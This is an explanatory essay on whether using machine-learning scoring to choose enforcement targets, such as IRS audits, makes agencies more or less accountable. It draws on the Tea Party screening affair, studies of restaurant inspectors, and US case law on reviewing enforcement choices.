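# Does Automating Enforcement Discretion with AI Increase or Erode Institutional Accountability?

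## Enforcement discretion, accountability, and what a model changes

Enforcement discretion is an agency's freedom to choose which suspected violations to pursue and how hard. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses this discretion whenever it picks a tax return to audit. According to the IRS's *Data Book, 2025*, Americans filed about 161.2 million individual income tax returns for tax year 2021, and the IRS has audited, or begun to audit, about 510,000 of them (one in 316).

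In many agencies, enforcement discretion has been dispersed among a large number of officials, each working through a separate pile of files. Agencies increasingly replace or steer this discretion with codified priorities, which are written down in a form that applies the same way to every case, such as a scoring formula or the goal of a machine-learning model. Engstrom and Ho (2020) report in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State* that the IRS, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Environmental Protection Agency are developing or using machine learning to direct investigators to high-risk people and firms. Whether such tools make an agency easier or harder to hold to account is disputed.

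### Why agencies choose, and what can go wrong

The simplest reason for discretion is limited staff. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) point out in *Automated Discretion* that a tax office would need far more people than it has to check every return fully. The IRS's *Compliance presence*, a summary of its enforcement work, describes a decade in which returns increased while the resources for auditing them shrank. Capacity can also change quickly. According to official figures reported by the tax news site Taxgirl (2026), the IRS started about 58,000 audits of individuals with incomes above $400,000 in fiscal year 2024 and about 43,000 the next year, while audits of everyone else fell from about 329,000 to 264,000.

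More staff would not remove the choice altogether, because most laws cover more than anyone wants to enforce. Until 1990, a Dutch police officer who stopped a speeding driver could write a ticket or give a warning, depending on the impression the driver made. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002), which gives this example, also shows the trouble with that freedom. In the old Dutch student-grant office, the head of the department once saw an applicant arrive by car and decided, on a personal whim, that anyone who could afford a car could pay for an education. The same office had a policy, based on its informal habits, of giving women smaller grants than men on the ground that they could sew their own clothes.

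Individual decisions can also add up to a hidden policy, visible only in totals that no individual official sees. For tax year 2021, the IRS audited about one in 15 people who reported $10 million or more, one in 198 of those who reported between $1 and $25,000, and one in 663 of those between $50,000 and $75,000. There may be good reasons for this pattern, but neither an auditor opening the next file nor the taxpayer sees it.

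Investigation also burdens people it clears. Of the 498,386 closed audits for that year, 65,979 (about 13%) ended with no change to the return. Those taxpayers still had to find their records, answer questions and wait, and some probably paid an accountant.

### What it means to hold an agency to account

The Dutch political scientist Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, here an agency or one of its officials, is obliged to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is narrower than the common use of "accountability" as general praise for good government, and an observer can check whether a given arrangement meets it.

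A forum can be a court, a legislature, an inspector general or, less formally, the press. The consequences may be a fine or a dismissal, but having to explain oneself in front of television cameras can also count, as can a report from an ombudsman who has no power to punish. For Bovens, consequences must be possible, but the forum need not impose them. Publishing information can help a forum, but it isn't enough for accountability, because an agency can put a formula on its website and still never face a body entitled to ask about it.

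Forums also have trouble finding the right actor. Many people work on a policy, some of them leave before it fails, and outsiders struggle to tell who contributed what. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. A forum can hold the whole organisation liable, hold the person at the top responsible, or try to establish each individual's share. Each approach has drawbacks. For example, the person at the top may have known nothing, and establishing individual shares takes evidence that the agency may not have kept.

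Applied to the choice of whom to pursue, the definition yields five questions:

1. Who set the priority?
2. Did anyone write it down?
3. Can an outsider detect the pattern of cases that it produces?
4. Can a forum compel the agency to give reasons?
5. Does anyone bear consequences if the priority was wrong or unlawful?

Question 1 is about who the actor is. Questions 2 and 3 are about whether a forum would have anything to examine, and their answers can differ. For example, an agency may have an unwritten habit that is obvious from its statistics, or a written formula whose effects nobody has measured. Question 4 is often the hard one in the United States, where courts since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) have presumed that they may not review an agency's decision not to act on a violation. Question 5 distinguishes accountability from discussion alone.

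### From street-level officials to system designers

*Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1980) is the standard account of dispersed discretion. Street-level bureaucrats are public employees who deal directly with citizens and have wide latitude over benefits and sanctions, such as police officers, welfare workers, teachers and lower-court judges. They have too many cases for the time available, so they invent routines for handling people in bulk. Lipsky argued that these routines and decisions together effectively become the policy, whatever the statute or the head office intended. The routines are fair and sensible at best, but at worst officials fall back on favouritism and stereotypes. Even so, Lipsky thought society was not prepared to hand decisions about people to "machines and programmed formats".

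Two decades later Bovens and Zouridis described Dutch agencies that had done much of that. Their main case is the same student-grant office. Its officials once knew many applicants personally and sometimes telephoned to ask how their studies were going. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters. But automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, and by the early 1980s officials did little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. Under a detailed statute of 1986, clerks typed in the forms and software worked out the grant. A person looked at the file only if the student objected. Later the students entered their own data, the clerks began to disappear too, and the office became a system-level bureaucracy, with the people who built and maintained the software at its core.

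After the change, discretion moved to the system's designers, who had to decide what a vague statutory term meant, which definition of income to use and which databases to connect. An administrative court rejected their interpretation of the law on students' travel expenses, which they had built into an algorithm. A court could therefore review a designer's choice, at least where a student had a decision to appeal. Bovens and Zouridis still asked to whom such designers were accountable for the rest of their choices.

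Grants differ somewhat from enforcement because an office processes every request and doesn't need to choose among them. The Dutch tax administration is a closer case. In the system that Zouridis and colleagues describe, the computer settled about 90% of some 11 million annual returns, and fraud-risk rules set the rest aside for officials. Officials could still use their judgement, but only on the files that the rules sent them. The content of the decision rules was "virtually untraceable", even for the IT experts, because the software had accumulated over many years. Data analysts also had considerable latitude in looking for suspicious patterns. The formal approval process had not changed, and ministers and senior managers still had to approve each new application.

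Some frontline judgement survives automation. De Boer and Raaphorst (2023), in *Automation and discretion*, used survey and factual data on 549 Dutch inspectors and found that automation reduced the discretion they felt they had. Automation also made their enforcement style both more legalistic and more accommodating, and the loss of felt discretion did not explain that effect. Zouridis and colleagues cite earlier Dutch research in which officials at automated agencies kept their freedom of interpretation but used it out of their managers' sight.

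### How an automated selection system works

A typical system goes from data to an objective function, a score, a threshold, a human check and an action. People make policy choices throughout.

The data might be tax returns, employers' wage reports and the results of past audits, and somebody decides which records to include. Past audits reveal errors only where earlier auditors looked, so a model trained on them can repeat those auditors' choices about where to look. Auditing some returns at random helps, and the IRS uses random sampling alongside computerised screening.

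The objective function is the quantity that the builders want the model to maximise or predict. Choosing it is the policy decision most easily mistaken for a technical one. An instruction to "find the most noncompliance", for example, could mean finding the most incorrect returns, the most additional tax per audit, or the most additional tax per hour of staff time. IRS results for tax year 2021 show how these objectives could direct audits towards different people. Among closed audits of people who reported income between $1 and $25,000, about 85% led to a change in the return, and the average recommendation was about $9,600 in additional tax. Among people who reported $10 million or more, only 57% of audits led to a change, but the average recommendation was about $175,000. Seeking the most incorrect returns would therefore favour auditing people with low incomes, while seeking the most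 dollars per audit would heavily favour auditing the very rich. Ranking by dollars per staff hour could give yet another result, since complex returns take longer to examine. These averages cover only returns that the IRS had already chosen to audit, so they are only a rough guide to what the next audit would yield.

The model then scores every return by estimating that quantity. The scores contain errors, which may fall more heavily on one group of taxpayers than another even if nobody intended it.

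Managers then set a threshold t, and the office opens an audit of return x when its score s(x) ≥ t. They choose t so that the number of audits matches the staff available, and they may set separate thresholds for different kinds of returns. In fiscal year 2024 the IRS had an explicit strategy of concentrating on high-income taxpayers and complex returns. An agency can carry out such a strategy without changing the model by setting aside some audits for those returns.

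An official may then review the case, and a decision that departs from the model's recommendation is called an override. Managers decide whether the official sees the score, how many minutes each file gets, and whether a written reason is required only for overrides. If overriding the model brings officials extra work and no benefit, they will probably rarely do it.

In the last step, the agency acts. The IRS conducts most of its audits by letter and others face to face. An audit by letter costs little, so it is worth opening for a smaller sum, which affects the earlier decision about which cases to pursue.

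### The case that automation increases accountability

Suppose a legislature suspects that an agency is targeting the wrong people. If individual officials choose the cases, it must question hundreds of them. Each can give a sincere reason for each file, and none of them may be responsible for the overall pattern. If a model chooses the cases, somebody had to specify its objective. Legislators can read that objective, ask why it counts incorrect returns instead of the dollars at stake, and order a different one before the first audit letter goes out.

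A model also makes the pattern of enforcement measurable. An inspector can run the model over every return, including those the agency never audited, and compare the results for different groups, or change one input and run it again. Nobody can rerun a human examiner's past decisions this way. Engstrom and Ho propose that agencies also reserve a random set of cases for officials to decide without the model, which would give courts and the public a baseline.

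Human inconsistency strengthens the case for automation. *The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence* (Haim, 2024) compares many high-volume decision systems to roulette, because outcomes depend on who receives the file, and notes that legal reform from outside has done little to help. *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?* (Bell, 2021) likewise presents AI as a possible answer to low-level officials who depart from policy. The software in the Dutch grant office could not see who came by car, so this could not influence its decisions. If a priority turns out to be unlawful, the agency can correct it in one place, whereas retraining a thousand officials might take years. On this view, automation also eases the problem of many hands, because a named executive can sign off on the objective and answer for it.

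### The case that automation erodes accountability

The opposing argument is that outsiders are unlikely to recognise the same written objective as policy. An analyst picks a target variable or a cut-off during ordinary technical work, without a legislative vote or press coverage. Calo and Citron (2020), in *The Automated Administrative State*, describe a Colorado benefits system that applied more than 900 rules the state had never put out for public comment, some of them contrary to law. Even a diligent reader may learn little from a complex model. Bell warns that the correlations inside such systems can be opaque and unintuitive, while under administrative law agencies are expected to judge people individually by criteria announced in advance.

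Automation also centralises power. A prejudiced inspector can harm only the people in one caseload, and other inspectors may be fairer, whereas a mistaken or malicious objective in a scoring system affects every case at once. When discretion is spread across many officials, leaders who want to go after their opponents need many of them to cooperate, but with a scoring system they may need only the few people who can edit the weights.

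Whoever controls a system may also control the evidence about it. In the 1990s, Sunnyvale, California, was a national model of government by performance measurement. Engstrom and Ho recount that when the city's performance index fell, the city changed the weights, and when that did not help, it dropped the overall measure. They conclude that agencies can use new systems to defeat oversight when they define their own measures and there is no clear baseline.

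Finally, automation may leave nobody to answer for a decision. The official can point to the score, the analyst to the specification, the vendor to the contract and the minister to the experts. In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm instead of nurses' assessments to set disabled residents' hours of home care. It cut an amputee's hours because the file recorded "no foot problems". The residents who sued had found errors that the agency had missed. According to Calo and Citron, state officials admitted during the lawsuit that they did not know how the system worked, and its creators and vendors could not or would not explain it.

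The Arkansas case gives defenders of automation some support, because a court extracted those admissions and stopped the state from using the system. But the residents could sue because they had lost something specific. Taxpayers who receive an audit letter do not learn from it how the IRS ranked everyone else, and those whom the model passes over get no letter. Haim places enforcement priorities among the matters that the law largely leaves to agencies, and expects algorithms there to operate in "grey holes" that judicial review barely reaches.

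## How accountable human enforcement choices are

Whether a model makes an agency more accountable depends partly on how accountable its officials were before. In one of the best-documented American examples, an IRS office used a list of words, rather than a model, to pick out cases.

### The tax-exempt screening affair

American charities and many "social welfare" organisations apply to the IRS for tax exemption. Charities may not take part in political campaigns, but social welfare organisations may, as long as campaigning is not their primary activity. In 2010 the IRS's Determinations Unit in Cincinnati screened the applications. It had a legitimate reason to look for groups that planned too much campaigning, but little guidance on how to do so, because the regulations did not define how to measure a group's primary activity.

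The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) is the IRS's independent watchdog. According to TIGTA (2013), a manager in Cincinnati asked a specialist around March 2010 to find applications from groups in the Tea Party, a conservative movement opposed to high taxes and government spending. The specialist searched for "Tea Party", "Patriots" and "9/12". In August the unit gave its staff a "Be On the Look Out" list with instructions to set aside applications from local Tea Party organisations. Staff interpreted the list for themselves, and by June 2011 they were also setting aside applications from groups concerned with government debt or taxes, groups that wanted to "make America a better place to live", and groups whose files criticised how the country was being run. Employees later said they had used "Tea Party" as shorthand for any application that might be political.

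Only first-line managers had approved the wording. When the director responsible for exempt organisations learned of the criteria in June 2011, she ordered an immediate change, and the list then referred neutrally to political, lobbying or advocacy organisations. The specialists thought this was too broad. In January 2012 they rewrote the entry without executive approval, so that it covered groups involved in "limiting/expanding government" or in teaching about the Constitution. A senior manager found out three months later.

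The applicants mostly heard nothing from the IRS. The unit stopped work on their cases for 13 months while it waited for guidance from Washington, and the manager in charge thought that work was continuing. By December 2012 the IRS had approved 108 of the 296 applications that the auditors reviewed and rejected none, and applicants had withdrawn 28. The remaining 160 had been open for an average of 574 days, whereas the IRS took an average of 238 days to finish other applications that needed further information. When the IRS did write to applicants, it often asked for information it did not need. Of 170 organisations that received requests for more information, 98 faced at least one unnecessary question, and 27 had to name their donors.

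The list was also a poor way to find political campaigning. TIGTA saw no sign of significant campaign activity in 91 of the 296 applications. From samples of applications that the unit had not set aside, it estimated very roughly that staff had missed another 185 with signs of such activity. None of the 16 missed applications in the samples came from a group with one of the three listed names, so a group planning to campaign could escape review if it had a different name.

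An IRS director argued that the office could not have been biased, because about two-thirds of the applications it set aside came from groups without the names on its list. The numbers alone could not settle the question. In July 2012 the IRS itself judged that about three-quarters of the social welfare applicants in the pile looked conservative, but more conservative groups may have been applying at the time. The list was much harder to explain away, because it named one political movement and anyone could understand it without statistics.

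A later audit shows that even a written list of criteria may not be enough to hold an agency accountable. After members of Congress asked whether the IRS had also singled out left-leaning groups, TIGTA's *Review of Selected Criteria Used to Identify Tax-Exempt Applications for Review* (2017) examined 17 of the 259 criteria that the IRS might have used since 2004. They included "Progressive", "Occupy" and "ACORN Successors", meaning offshoots of a network of community organisations. The IRS had kept a tracking sheet of every application set aside in the Tea Party cases, but it had no such record for 16 of these 17 criteria.

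TIGTA's auditors had to search organisations' names for the words in the criteria. They found 146 politically active applicants whose cases the IRS had processed while one of the criteria was in use, or because of it. They could confirm that staff had relied on the criterion in 83 cases, but not in the other 63. All five Occupy cases took more than a year, although 53 of the 61 Progressive cases took less. Because of the missing records, TIGTA did not judge whether any of the 17 criteria had been appropriate. The list was enough to prove that a policy existed, but proving whom it affected also required a log of cases.

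The affair did have consequences. The acting head of the IRS resigned within days of the 2013 report. The IRS abolished the lists that June, carried out all nine of the auditors' recommendations and later dropped the separate screening step. In 2015 a bipartisan Senate committee report blamed managers for neglecting their duties, and found that most of the groups set aside were conservative but some were left-leaning. The Justice Department closed its investigation the same year without bringing charges. In 2017 the IRS apologised in a court settlement with some of the groups.

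### Two inspectors in the same kitchen

Most front-line judgement leaves less evidence than a list does. Agencies could examine it by having two officials decide the same case independently, but they rarely do because this doubles the work.

King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, began a randomised trial of peer review among its restaurant inspectors in 2014. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, and Becky Elias, who managed the county's food programme, led the trial and described it in *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* (2019). They randomly assigned half of the inspectors to peer review. For 16 weeks, those inspectors spent one day a week visiting restaurants with a colleague. The two scored each restaurant separately and then compared notes. The other inspectors kept working alone.

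The paired inspectors cited major items of the health code differently in 60% of inspections, even when they saw identical conditions and agreed about the risks. The 60% is a share of inspections, not items, so a pair could agree on most of the roughly fifty items on the form and still differ on a major one. Ho gives the example of two Seattle inspectors who saw the same restaurant prepare Caesar salad dressing with raw eggs and disagreed about whether this was a violation.

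*Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho, 2017) compared more than 28,000 solo inspections by the peer review and control groups. Peer review increased the number of violations inspectors detected by 17% to 19% and made inspectors more consistent with one another. Much of the increase came from inspectors who had previously been reluctant to cite anyone. The county made peer review permanent, although substantial differences between inspectors remained.

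Inspectors can also differ in whom they are strict with. Ho (2017), in *Equity in the Bureaucracy*, studied 58,594 routine inspections by 34 King County inspectors between 2007 and 2014, using this model:

E(Y_ijt) = γ_i + φ_j + λ_i A_j + α_t

Here Y_ijt is the number of points for serious violations that inspector i gave restaurant j in year t. γ_i is the inspector's general strictness, φ_j covers the restaurant's constant traits, including its usual hygiene, and α_t accounts for yearly changes. A_j equals 1 if the restaurant serves Asian food and 0 otherwise, so λ_i measures how much stricter an inspector is with Asian restaurants in particular, relative to colleagues. The model can separate the inspector's effect from the restaurant's because the county moves inspectors to new areas every few years, so different inspectors score the same restaurant.

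Nearly every inspector gave Asian restaurants worse scores, which Ho attributes largely to real differences in food handling. But the size of the gap varied by inspector, and an inspector's overall strictness did not predict it well. Some inspectors were lenient overall but relatively hard on Asian restaurants. An analyst with eight years of uniform records could detect this pattern, although no owner could have done so from a single inspection report. Human discretion is therefore somewhat easier to measure than advocates of automation sometimes suggest.

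Other officials differ even more than restaurant inspectors do. Ho cites figures showing that approval rates among judges who decide US disability claims range from 4% to 98%. Among immigration judges in New York, the rate of granting asylum ranges from 6% to 91%, although the court assigns cases without regard to their merits. Enforcement can also depend on factors that are hard to defend as policy. A Harvard Business School working paper, reported on by the food news site The Counter, estimated that food inspectors might cite 9.9% more violations if their daily schedules did not affect their inspections.

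*Managing Street-Level Arbitrariness* (Ho and Sherman, 2017), a review of the research, describes inconsistency as endemic among front-line officials. Ho and Sherman found few rigorous studies of how to reduce it, but concluded from those that continuing checks such as peer review and monitoring work better than later audits and appeals. This is a difficulty for accountability because courts and inspectors general usually review decisions after they are made.

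### Unwritten categories

People usually defend variation in enforcement by saying that officials respond to the details of each case. Critics of some American prosecutors rely on this idea when they object to policies such as never charging people with marijuana possession. They argue that prosecutors should consider each case individually and that only a legislature may exempt a whole category of crime.

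Prosecutors have long declined to enforce whole categories of law, so the idea that they decide each case on its individual facts is largely a myth. Around 1930 the political scientist Schuyler Wallace asked district attorneys across the country whether they ever used their discretion to nullify old or unpopular laws. Almost all of the roughly 300 who replied said there were laws they never enforced. Common examples were bans on adultery and Sunday trading, and parts of the traffic code. At various times and places, prosecutors have also routinely ignored lynching, domestic violence and crimes by police officers. They do weigh individual facts in many cases, and a survey like Wallace's cannot show what share of their decisions were made by category.

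Over the past decade, some elected prosecutors, usually called reformist or progressive, have begun publishing formal policies on which offences their offices will normally not prosecute. In conventional offices, junior prosecutors and middle managers tend to settle the same questions informally. The published policies have drawn most of the political reaction, while offices that follow the same practices without writing them down give critics much less to attack. Texas and Georgia have banned categorical non-enforcement, and voters have removed several reformist prosecutors partly because of such policies.

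Two objections to a published exemption still deserve an answer. People learn in advance that they can break a law, and a rigid exemption prevents a prosecutor from prosecuting an unusually serious case. Neither objection depends on the claim that everyone else decides one case at a time.

### Quiet changes at the top

*Accountability for Nonenforcement* (Velikonja 2018) describes a similar reward for silence in federal agencies. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices lenders, brought 66 enforcement actions in the year to March 2017. In the months after its director left in November 2017, it brought one action, against Wells Fargo, and dropped cases already under way despite vigorous objections from its enforcement staff. The bureau did not announce that it was stopping enforcement.

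The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also seemed to pull back. From 2013 to 2016, it won settlements or penalties of at least $1 million from an average of about 29 Wall Street firms a year. After a new chair took over in 2017, it brought one new case of that size in the rest of the fiscal year and three in the following four months. At the earlier rate, it would have brought nine or ten in those four months. The SEC's leaders denied that anything had changed.

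Velikonja does not claim to have proved that the SEC had a secret policy. The SEC's enforcement staff was shrinking, and a few months is a short period to judge by. The problem is that the public could not tell a change of policy from a shortage of staff, but the firms' lawyers, who had close contacts at the SEC, probably could.

She attributes the secrecy partly to legal risk. Despite the presumption in *Heckler v. Chaney*, courts may intervene if an agency adopts a general policy of non-enforcement so extreme that it abandons its duties. Announcing such a policy gives opponents evidence to use in court. Texas and 25 other states persuaded the courts to block a programme, announced under President Obama, that would have deferred the deportation of many immigrants. If an agency quietly stops suing banks, opponents have no document to take to court.

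Velikonja argues that the law is biased towards small, well-advised and often wealthy groups. A government cannot offer relief to millions of immigrants without telling them about it, but a few dozen banks can learn from their lawyers that they are unlikely to face enforcement.

Velikonja would leave most of the remedy to politics. She would require agencies to disclose significant changes in enforcement, and ideally they would also publish the raw data. Agencies now choose which statistics to report and favour those that are easy to manipulate. There is some evidence that disclosure leads to scrutiny. When the SEC chair announced a crackdown on minor violations in 2013, Congress questioned both the plan and how the SEC carried it out. Velikonja concedes that Congress may ask fewer questions when the president's party controls it.

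### What many officials can do

Officials who decide cases separately still offer some protections that a formula does not. They can notice things that nobody thought to put on a form. One King County inspector with 18 years' experience routinely asked deli managers to take their meat slicers apart, because a slicer that looks spotless can be contaminated inside, and he could teach managers who did not know how. Another inspector, dealing with an owner who speaks little English, might cite only the most dangerous violations so that the owner knows what to fix first. The same freedom produces much of the inconsistency that Ho measured, and it would be hard to remove all of that inconsistency without losing some of these protections.

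Officials can also refuse orders, talk to the press and testify. In 2013 a King County inspector went on local television anonymously and accused the department of "turning a blind eye" to ethnic restaurants. Ho also describes an inspector who sued the county in 2006, saying it had dismissed him for refusing to go easy on such restaurants. The county settled for $125,000. The head of the department said it held every restaurant to the same standard, and a settlement does not prove the allegation. But both inspectors knew from the inside how the department worked and could describe it to outsiders, at some risk to themselves.

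Officials don't always resist biased enforcement. In the tax-exempt affair, staff and managers told TIGTA that nobody outside the IRS had influenced the criteria. The bias came from front-line staff, and the specialists undid their director's correction. The public parts of TIGTA's timeline record staff complaints in 2010 about slow guidance and letter templates, but none about the use of political names. Resistance can also obstruct lawful policies. In some prosecutors' offices, junior staff have worked against non-prosecution policies set by the elected chief prosecutor.

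Spreading enforcement decisions across many officials probably protects people from wrongful pursuit better than it protects the public from neglect. A leader needs many officials' cooperation to pursue an opponent, but may be able to drop a case against a guilty friend simply by refusing to proceed. The consumer bureau dropped the cases despite its staff's objections.

Spreading decisions across many officials also limits the effect of one person's mistakes, but only if the officials judge separately. Once the Cincinnati unit shared its list, the same mistake could affect any application that passed through the office. The list stayed in use for more than 18 months.

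### Answers to the five questions

Human enforcement discretion is least accountable when it comes to identifying who set a priority. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration interviewed specialists and managers in Cincinnati and still could not establish who had created the IRS's expanded criteria for identifying Tea Party cases. IRS officials eventually explained that the criteria combined different specialists' answers about how they spotted these cases. Prosecutors and agency heads also often leave their priorities unwritten, since this lets them avoid both lawsuits and political trouble.

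Outsiders can sometimes detect the pattern of enforcement cases, but only if the records are uniform and somebody is willing to analyse them. Even then, the reason for the pattern may stay hidden, as it did at the SEC.

Human officials do best at giving reasons, at least for a recent decision in a single case. An oversight body can question the person who made the decision and compare the answers with colleagues' accounts. But memories fade and people leave. For its 2017 audit, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) tried to interview 21 former employees, and only three agreed. The files were little help because staff had not recorded why they set particular applications aside. TIGTA had recommended in 2013 that the IRS start recording these reasons, when many of the cases had already been open for more than a year. The IRS offered only to check whether the extra paperwork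 would delay cases.

Officials can face consequences over enforcement choices, but these fall unevenly. The acting head of the IRS lost his job over a list that specialists in Cincinnati had compiled. Accountability also depends heavily on whether the people affected know enough to complain. The Tea Party groups could show reporters and members of Congress their letters from the IRS. When the consumer bureau quietly decides not to pursue a lender, the lender's borrowers have no such evidence and may never learn that anyone made a decision.

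## When courts can review the choice of whom to pursue

Even if those borrowers learned that the bureau had dropped a case against their lender, an American court would probably refuse to hear their challenge. Courts decide whether they may review a decision before they decide whether it was lawful, and many challenges to enforcement choices fail at that first stage. Judges developed the rules on what courts may review for choices that people make, and it is unsettled how those rules apply when a model makes the choice.

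### The presumption against review

The leading case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), began with prisoners in Texas and Oklahoma who faced execution by lethal injection. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the drugs for medical use but not for executions. The prisoners feared that untrained staff would give the injections and that death might not be quick or painless. They asked the FDA to put warnings on the drugs, seize them from prisons and recommend prosecutions. The FDA refused because it doubted that it had jurisdiction. It said that even if it did, it would use its discretion not to act, because it generally acted in this area only against serious dangers to public health or blatant fraud.

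An appeals court found the refusal irrational. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent, and the majority did not decide whether the FDA had been right. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the main statute on how federal agencies work and how people can sue them, allows challenges to most agency decisions, including failures to act. But it exempts decisions "committed to agency discretion by law". The Court read the exemption to cover cases where judges have no meaningful standard for assessing the agency's choice, and presumed that it covers refusals to enforce.

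Justice William Rehnquist reasoned that an agency knows more than a judge about what it must consider before acting: whether a violation occurred, whether it would win, whether the case fits its wider policies and whether its staff would be more useful elsewhere. He added that a refusal to act generally does not use the government's coercive power against anyone. When an agency does act, the action gives a court "a focus for judicial review". Finally, he compared a refusal to a prosecutor's decision not to indict, which has traditionally belonged to the executive branch.

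Congress can rebut the presumption by giving an agency guidelines. In *Dunlop v. Bachowski* (1975), a union member wanted the Secretary of Labor to sue to overturn a union election. Congress had written that the Secretary "shall" investigate such complaints and "shall" sue if he found probable cause, so the Supreme Court allowed courts to review his refusal. The *Chaney* majority also left open whether courts could review a policy that amounted to abdicating an agency's duties, or a refusal that violated someone's constitutional rights. Justice William Brennan added the example of an official who takes a bribe not to enforce the law.

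The abdication exception is unlikely to apply to many models. According to Engstrom and Ho, courts are reluctant to find abdication when an agency does at least some enforcement, and a tool that only narrows the list of targets would not normally count as abdication. A ranking always puts some cases at the top, so an agency can point to those cases even if the model scores one kind of violation so low that inspectors never reach it.

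Statutes like the one in *Dunlop* give courts more scope to review enforcement choices. Engstrom and Ho think a court could use such a statute to require an agency to explain the structure of an enforcement model, and perhaps its precise specification. But these statutes are rare. In a 2013 case under the same labour law, an appeals court held that the Secretary had to give reasons but did not have to open the department's files.

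Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed that the FDA should win but rejected the presumption against review. He would have reviewed the refusal to enforce and upheld it, because the FDA had explained in writing that it saw other problems as more pressing. An agency that ranks cases with a model could often meet that standard by stating what the model ranks and why. Under the majority's rule, the agency usually doesn't have to give a court its reasons.

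### One decision or a general policy

Lower courts have looked for limits to *Chaney*. One important attempt is *Crowley Caribbean Transport, Inc. v. Pena* (1994), from the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The shipping company Crowley ran American-flag ships to a port on Panama's Atlantic coast. Lykes, a subsidised American rival, planned to send foreign-flag ships to a port on the Pacific coast, about 90 minutes away by truck. Crowley thought the law protected it from this competition. The federal Maritime Administrator decided that the services did not compete, because the two ports were on different trade routes.

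The court held that if this was a decision not to enforce the law against Lykes, the court could not review it, even though the Administrator had relied on an interpretation of a statute, which judges are well able to assess. Prosecutors, too, sometimes drop a case because they think the law would not support a conviction, and nobody can challenge that decision in court.

However, the court distinguished a "single-shot" decision like this from a general enforcement policy, which judges may be able to review. A general policy depends less on the facts of a particular case and is more likely to be a direct interpretation of the statute. It also carries a greater risk that the agency is abdicating its statutory responsibilities. Agencies tend to explain general policies more clearly too, whereas judges reviewing a single refusal to enforce may have to piece together the reasons from form letters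 and side comments.

By this test a scoring model looks like a general policy. Its designers fix the formula before anyone opens a file, and the agency applies it to every case. Engstrom and Ho point out that some courts have been more willing to review a standard that is permanent or "mechanical" in form. But the D.C. Circuit had in mind policies that agencies had set out in a regulation or a general statement. If an agency does not disclose its formula, a court may see only a series of individual decisions.

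Price observes in *Law enforcement as political question* that even some courts that distinguish single decisions from general policies have not applied the distinction consistently. The Supreme Court has also rejected lawsuits that challenge how an agency runs a whole programme instead of a particular action that harmed the person suing. A challenger therefore has to describe the model as general enough to escape *Chaney* but specific enough to count as a single action.

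### Who may sue over priorities

In 2021 the Department of Homeland Security issued written guidelines that gave priority to arresting and deporting suspected terrorists, dangerous criminals and people who had recently entered the country unlawfully. Texas and Louisiana sued, arguing that Congress had said the department "shall" arrest certain other people, including some who were leaving prison after a criminal conviction. A district court agreed that the guidelines were unlawful and found that they would cost the states money.

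In *United States v. Texas* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court ended the case by holding that the states lacked standing, the right to bring the claim in a federal court. Justice Brett Kavanaugh accepted that losing money is an injury, but said it was not one that courts could remedy here. He found no tradition of courts ordering the executive branch to make more arrests. Under a 1973 precedent, a person who does not face prosecution cannot contest a prosecutor's policy towards someone else. Kavanaugh also noted that five administrations in a row had set priorities for these arrests because they lacked the resources to make them all.

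This is a serious problem for the argument that written priorities make an agency easier to hold to account. The states lost even though the department had written its priorities down, a judge had found them unlawful, and the states relied on the same word, "shall", that had allowed review in *Dunlop*. The Congressional Research Service (2023), which advises Congress, thought the decision would probably also affect states' challenges to federal enforcement policies outside immigration.

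The Court listed some situations that might come out differently. People may claim that their own prosecution was discriminatory. Congress may create a legal right for people harmed by a failure to enforce the law, which could help someone like the union member in *Dunlop*. The result might also change if the executive branch wholly abandoned its duties, or if a policy gave people legal benefits as well as sparing them arrest, as did the Obama programme that Texas and other states had earlier blocked. Finally, the Court suggested that policies on keeping people in detention after arrest might raise a different question, which leaves more room to challenge tools such as the one immigration officers use to recommend detention or release.

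### Why targets fare little better

People whom an agency does pursue have a stronger position in principle, because courts presume that they can review final action against someone, but that review may come late. In *FTC v. Standard Oil* (1980), an oil company challenged the Federal Trade Commission's decision to issue a complaint against it. The Supreme Court held that starting a case is not final agency action, so the company had to go through the proceedings first. The expense and disruption of defending itself did not justify earlier review.

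By the end of the proceedings, it may be too late for a target to challenge its selection. Engstrom and Ho consider both outcomes. If the target wins, the court need not ask how the agency chose it, and the law does not treat the cost of a defence as a compensable injury. If the target loses, the agency can argue that any flaw in its selection method was a harmless error because it found a real violation. A taxpayer therefore has no practical way to get a ruling on the scoring model, whether the audit ends with no change or finds that they owe money.

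Engstrom and Ho report from their interviews that some agencies have deliberately piloted AI in areas where courts were unlikely to examine it.

A target could instead claim unequal treatment. This claim can succeed only if the agency singled the target out because of race or another reason that the Constitution forbids, so showing that other people did the same thing and escaped is not enough. *United States v. Armstrong* (1996) shows how hard this is to prove. Black defendants charged with dealing crack cocaine in Los Angeles produced a list of 24 similar cases that the public defender's office had closed in one year, all with black defendants. The Supreme Court held that they were not entitled even to see the prosecutors' records without some evidence that prosecutors had spared people of other races in a similar situation. To win the claim, they would also have had to show a discriminatory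 purpose.

### What score logs could prove

A score log records the score a model gave each case and what the agency did next. In principle it contains the evidence that the defendants in *Armstrong* lacked, because it covers people the agency passed over as well as those it pursued. If two taxpayers received the same high score and an official audited only one, the log would show it. With thousands of such pairs, an analyst could test whether officials override the model more often for one group than for another. TIGTA could not make even a much simpler comparison in its 2017 review of the screening criteria, because IRS records were missing.

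However, the agency holds the log. Under *Armstrong*, a defendant needs evidence about similar people before a court will order disclosure, and the log may be the only source of that evidence. A published audit, a leak or a successful records request could give the defendant that evidence. Many enforcement files also do not record race, so an analyst would have to estimate it.

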